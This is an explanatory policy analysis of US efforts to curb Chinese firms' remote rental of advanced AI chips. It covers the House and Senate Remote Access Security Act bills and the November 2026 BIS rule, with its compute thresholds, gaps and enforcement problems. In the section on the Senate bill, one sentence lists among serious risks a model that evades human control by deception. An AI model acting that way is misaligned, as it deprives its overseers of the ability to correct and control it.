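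The training reports might also have missed important Chinese models. Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. By DeepSeek's own figures, training V3 took about 2 percent of that. If the Department had kept that threshold, DeepSeek could have trained V3 in a single American data center without triggering a report. ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia, equal to about 90,000 H100s, could reach the threshold in roughly 60 days. But the proposal covered only US providers and their foreign resellers, so a Malaysian company renting out its own chips would not have had to report.

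Industry objected mainly to checking every foreign customer, however small. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, through which industry executives advise the president, criticized the idea in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, the complaints were that such checks would do little against cyberattacks, raise privacy problems, and make American providers less competitive. This criticism came before the Department published its text, so it applies more to the general identity checks than to the AI reports. Checking only customers who use very large amounts of computing, as Egan and Heim proposed, would avoid most of the cost, but it would miss the small accounts that hackers use, which were the original reason for the 2021 order.

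The comment period ended on April 29, 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This removed the instruction behind the training reports but left Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks in place. King observed in May 2026 that the big American cloud companies apparently do not tell the government how much they rent to Chinese customers, which suggests that no general reporting duty had followed by then.

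### Remote access in BIS's rules and guidance

BIS meanwhile dealt with remote access through rules on things it could already control. Its *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), added a license requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. A foreign customer could still rent chips in the United States, but might need a license to send the finished weights abroad.

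Foreign companies could still get around this through American subsidiaries. If a US provider hands the weights to a foreign company's subsidiary in California, the weights have not yet left the country. BIS therefore added a "red flag", a warning sign that a company must look into before it goes ahead. It applied to providers who help train such a model for a customer with a foreign headquarters or parent. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) says it was meant to help US providers spot the risk that a subsidiary would pass the weights on. The red flag did not prohibit the rental. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that month.

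In guidance issued at the same time, BIS warned that exporters might need a license if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use their chips to train models for Chinese-headquartered customers, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. US persons who supported such training could also need a license. The guidance applied existing end-use rules to the cloud and did not restrict ordinary commercial training. It also covered only those who knew about the intended use, and a chip seller two contracts away from the user may not know.

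The January 2026 rule that made licensed H200 sales to China possible required applicants to show that the buyer would check its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. BIS had recognized this kind of condition in its 2009 letter. The requirement applied only to chips sold under the rule, so it did not stop a Chinese company from renting Blackwells in Malaysia.

### What the House bill would allow

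The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the EAR, covers exports, reexports and foreign transfers. A House bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683), would add remote access to that list. It defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under US export jurisdiction from a location other than the item's. An engineer in Shanghai using an Nvidia server would fit that part of the definition whether the server was in Malaysia or Virginia, so the bill would cover both the third-country route and the US-based route. On a literal reading, it would not cover an engineer who flew to Malaysia and worked inside the data center.

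Two further conditions narrow the definition. The Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The access must also be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. Because negligence is enough, this second condition excludes little beyond access that occurs despite reasonable care. The bill applies the condition to the foreign user's access, although carelessness is easier to imagine in the provider. The bill leaves the 2018 law's standard of intent for criminal cases unchanged.

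Most of the remaining text adds remote access to the law's existing provisions on licensing, penalties and enforcement. Several of these additions cover the company that provides the access as well as the person who uses it. BIS could then require a provider to get a license, set conditions on the license, and penalize violations, as it does for exporters.

The bill would not restrict any rental on the day it became law, because the Secretary would first have to determine that there was a serious risk and then write rules. It specifies no chip, customer or threshold, and sets no deadline for the rules. The Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees what risk the rules address, how they address it and what they may cost the economy, but would not need the committees' approval. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes the bill as an authorization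 that depends on a finding of risk. This is more accurate than Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), which overstates the bill by describing it as a prohibition on unlicensed remote access to controlled items.

This differs greatly from the bill's forerunner. The Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in July 2023, would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by entities in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed it largely because Chinese customers could go elsewhere, as Fist, Heim and Schneider had also argued. Their objection does not apply to the Remote Access Security Act as written, though a future administration could use the Act to impose much the same ban.

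### How the Senate version differs

Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, on December 17, 2025. It has the same name and basic design as the House bill but would give BIS much less discretion.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, the list of specifically controlled goods, software and technology |
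| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, organizations and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Service | Any network connection, including the cloud | IaaS only |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

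The Senate text would still cover many of the rentals that concern supporters of controls. Advanced AI chips are on the Commerce Control List, and the text includes organizations whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the four countries, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba would count. But a Chinese company's employees working in California would fall outside the definition, even if they used the same chips for the same project as colleagues in Shanghai.

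The restriction to IaaS is a bigger weakness. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a company could train its model on a managed platform instead of renting bare machines. The provider supplies more of the software on such a platform, but the customer still gets a model trained on controlled chips. IAPS recommends that the Senate extend the bill to platform services but still cover only listed items. This seems sensible, because otherwise a provider could escape the control by repackaging its product.

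The risk test may also be hard to meet. The senators' examples of serious risks include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, conducts cyberattacks against a wide range of targets, or evades human control by deception. Requiring that use of an item has already "demonstrated" such a risk could prevent BIS from acting before the harm is evident. But the test concerns the item and not each customer, so on a looser reading, one well-documented misuse of a type of chip might justify controls on everyone the bill covers.

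The House text, by contrast, risks covering too much. IAPS reads it as covering software used over the internet, including access to AI models themselves. Such access has already been the subject of a dispute over export rules. In a letter, the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic, the American AI developer, that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter left unclear whether letting someone use a model remotely, without sending the weights, counted as an export. Anthropic shut off access. The House text would give BIS a clearer basis for such a restriction, but the same authority could extend to a great deal of ordinary software. IAPS does not consider this a reason to leave software out, but it wants Congress to define what BIS may and may not control.

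### Progress through Congress

The House passed an earlier Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. Lawler introduced the current version, H.R. 2683, on April 7, 2025. That summer McCormick and Wyden filed an amendment to add it to the annual defense bill, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. The House passed the Act as a separate bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so the attempt to attach it to the defense bill evidently failed. The Act then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had S. 3519.

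On June 29, 2026, Lawler tried again to add the measure to the defense bill, with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment repeats the House text and adds a yearly Pentagon report on how the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force uses AI, including its access to American and allied chips. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to MeriTalk.

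In early December the defense bill became the most likely way for new chip controls to pass. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills to it. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It won't be clear whether the package includes the Remote Access Security Act until Congress publishes the final text.

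The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would burden providers much less because it relies on voluntary reporting. The industry would accept this more easily, and the government might learn more than it knows now. But a provider with a valuable Chinese customer has little reason to report that customer, and a report would not give BIS the power to stop the rental.

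## Does the November 2026 rule close the loophole?

The November 2026 rule closes much of the third-country route if BIS enforces it and does not license the rentals it covers. It leaves the US-based route open, and a Chinese company can still rent a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips abroad without anyone needing a license.

### How the rule works

BIS restricted the chips that make a rental possible rather than redefining renting as an export. A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips if the person doing so knows they will serve a data center that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The threshold is more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of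 the chips involved, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Suppose again that a cloud company in Indonesia wants to buy controlled chips and rent them to a customer in Shanghai. Before November 19, the seller could ignore the customer, because neither the buyer nor its parent was Chinese. Now the seller needs a license if it knows the customer will use more than the threshold amount. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also, in effect, created a know-your-customer duty for large rentals. It expects sellers and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

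The Indonesian company might instead buy the chips for local customers and rent them to a tenant in Shanghai a year later. The chips don't move, but the EAR treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. The owner or operator of the data center would therefore need a license before starting the new service, even if another company had imported the chips. This part of the rule comes closest to regulating the rental.

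A provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A provider also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made product, because the EAR's normal exemption for foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content does not apply here.

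Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they keep serving those companies without one, they "face future export restrictions." That threat is serious for a provider that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips, but weaker for one whose data center is full and whose Chinese tenant has signed for five years or more.

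BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule could be close to a ban or little more than a registration scheme. On paper, it treats renting more leniently than buying. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* points out that the easier licensing policy of January 2026 for chips such as the H200 applied only to deliveries to China and Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial if it wanted to buy those chips, whereas a Malaysian provider that wants to rent it much better ones now gets a case-by-case review.

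The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement as long as BIS receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Southeast Asia. They are still subject to § 744.24, which applies to data centers "wherever located", so Oracle would still need a license for new chips to serve ByteDance in Malaysia.

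In the rule, BIS writes "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires the change. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two presidents had agreed to use the term. The rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips, and the new name does not limit the rule to systems smarter than people.

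### How much computing the threshold allows

Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 4,500 by 8 gives a TPP of about 36,000, so up to 333 B200s stay below the threshold. Some versions of the chip run faster, at about 40,000 TPP, which lowers the limit to 300. The limit for the older H100 is about 760.

INF Tech's documented rental of 2,300 chips is about 7 times the threshold, Tencent's of 15,000 is about 45 times, and ByteDance's of 36,000 is about 108 times. The rule would cover all three rentals unless an exception applied.

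A customer just below the threshold could still do a good deal. AI developers usually train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and a B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak. Real training runs achieve only part of that, often around 40 percent. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 333 chips would therefore perform:

333 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

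Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A customer with 333 B200s could do the same amount of computation in a little over four months, or about five if it used the chips no more efficiently than DeepSeek did.

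V3 surprised many people in December 2024, but it is no longer a leading model. The same 333 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model on a single unlicensed rental, but it still allows smaller training runs, experiments, and adapting or running finished models. Because training methods have improved since 2024, a developer could now train a better model than V3 with the same amount of computing.

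TPP measures how fast chips can compute, and the rule sets no limit on how long a customer may use them. Egan and Heim's KYC plan would have counted a customer's total computation instead, so a small cluster running for long enough would eventually have triggered a check. BIS's measure is simpler because a provider can tell from the contract how the rule applies before the rental starts. But it also lets a customer legally avoid the rule by renting fewer chips for longer.

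### What the rule leaves open

The largest gap is for chips located in the United States. Section 744.24 covers only exports, reexports and foreign transfers, so an American cloud company can still rent chips in Virginia to a Chinese customer. BIS's advisory opinions still appear to protect the service itself. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule substantially narrows BIS's earlier position but does not overturn all of it.

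The November 2026 rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on model weights that BIS never enforced. That control might have stopped a Chinese customer from bringing to China a model it had trained in Virginia.

Chinese companies have apparently avoided American data centers so far, but they may be more willing to use them if they lose access to chips in Southeast Asia. Fist, Heim and Schneider would probably see that as progress, since they preferred to keep the chips on US soil. Anyone who thinks Chinese companies should not use these chips at all would want Congress to close this route too, as the House version of the Remote Access Security Act would allow.

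The rule may leave another gap because it is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers combined. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to computing power for "companies", and law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Under a per-customer limit, a provider could rent 300 B200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, 3,000 chips in all, without a license. With a combined limit, the second of those rentals would put the provider over. A combined limit fits BIS's aim better, but it would also force a provider with many small Chinese customers to apply for a license. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address the threshold and the method of adding up computing power in their comments to BIS.

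On either reading, one customer could rent 300 chips from each of several unconnected providers. This would be a poor way to train a single large model, since the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running finished models or trying out many small ones. Each provider would see only its own share. It is also unclear whether data centers count as "linked" if the customer connects them itself.

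The knowledge standard is a problem when customers lie. It doesn't protect a seller who ignores obvious signs of a Chinese tenant, but if a Singaporean shell company hides its owner well, both the chip seller and the cloud provider may check it honestly and find nothing. The provider knows how many chips the shell company rents, while the seller may know only what the provider tells it. The duty to get a license when a data center's use changes is therefore important, because it falls on the provider, which has the best information. But the provider also has the most to lose by reporting a valuable customer.

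BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it does not consider them a comparable security threat. The exemption will be hard to police. ByteDance, the largest documented renter, needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos on TikTok, and it could use the same chips to train a language model at night. Power and traffic data might reveal the difference, but unless someone checks that data, there would be little reason to trust a customer's assurance that it runs only recommendations.

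### Will BIS enforce it?

Enforcing the rule would be difficult even for a well-staffed agency. It requires different evidence from enforcing a ban on smuggling. An inspector can count the chips in a Malaysian data center, but the count does not show who is using them. To find out, BIS needs contracts, billing records and information about who really owns the customers, and foreign companies hold most of this. BIS also has to process applications from providers with large Chinese tenants and from sellers shipping to five more countries.

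BIS can pressure foreign providers by refusing them future chips or adding them to the Entity List. It also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats may work on governments that want American chips, but they could also make governments less willing to help inspectors, who need local permission. Singapore has already distanced itself from enforcing American export controls.

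It is also unclear whether BIS wants to enforce the rule, because it took the unusual step of saying that other agencies wrote it. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had earlier reported that Commerce itself was completing such a rule.

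The statement came during a public dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but that Commerce, which was in charge, had not done so, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. President Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blowup", and called both views acceptable. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed a week after issuing the rule, which suggests that the pressure had some effect.

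The history of the AI Diffusion Rule is a reason for caution. One of its aims was to limit China's use of offshore data centers, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes. After abandoning it, Commerce took about a year and a half to issue a replacement. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used. The rule remained on BIS's books throughout but did not prevent this.

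### Disputes over the law

*China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes rentals before November 2026 as legal, and BIS's advisory opinions support this. But in the new rule, BIS takes a position on the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable".

The argument is probably about the delivery of the chips, since the EAR did not cover the rental service itself. If a provider built a data center for a single Chinese company, BIS might argue that this company was the real recipient of the chips and that the seller needed a license under the 2023 headquarters test. Providers would answer that they own and run the hardware and the tenant only uses it. This answer gets weaker the more of the construction the tenant paid for.

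BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 guidance that sellers still needed a license to supply chips to China-linked companies. The guidance let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice", as long as they otherwise followed the rules. BIS also reminded companies of its procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes this as a possible sign of tougher enforcement.

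To get a license by February, existing providers must describe their Chinese rentals to BIS, which might penalize them for how they obtained the chips. A provider that is unsure whether its past purchases were legal may prefer to end the rentals quietly or continue them without telling BIS. BIS would learn more if it promised not to penalize providers for earlier rentals they disclose in full, though this would also protect some companies that knowingly helped Chinese customers avoid the controls.

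BIS may also have needed authorization from Congress. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that the Remote Access Security Act would authorize BIS to regulate remote access, and Gibson Dunn described the bill as an express mandate that BIS did not yet have. A provider could argue that such a bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

BIS defends the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls". The Export Control Reform Act lets the agency restrict the delivery of an item because of what the recipient will do with it, and BIS has long done so for weapons programs. This is a good argument for new shipments, where a chip crosses a border and BIS attaches a condition. It is weaker when a data center already has its chips and accepts a new customer, because only the user changes, and BIS said in 2009 that providing computing power to a user was not an export. A court might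 still accept that the chip's use has changed. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so a challenger would have to show that BIS exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. An explicit law would remove most of this doubt.

### Reactions

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee, welcomed the rule as a sign that the United States was serious about closing loopholes. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that it would affect China much more than blacklisting one company. That is plausible given how much computing power China was expected to rent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays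 long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). But the rule will not end all of those rentals, because small rentals, exempt uses and licensed services can continue.

Nvidia, which had strongly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, declined to comment. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major effects on many industries and advises companies to consider objecting during the comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027. BIS can revise the rule in response.

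China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead. It said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents, who met in Shenzhen that week.

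China has not retaliated so far. On November 24, its commerce ministry extended a pause on restrictions on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and military equipment, and letting the pause expire would have been an easy way to respond. The Straits Times reports that Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies.

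That harm may not be clear for some time. The extended pause and other parts of the trade truce expire on January 10, 2027, more than five weeks before existing providers must have their licenses. Beijing may therefore have to decide whether to renew the truce before it knows how many rentals BIS will allow.
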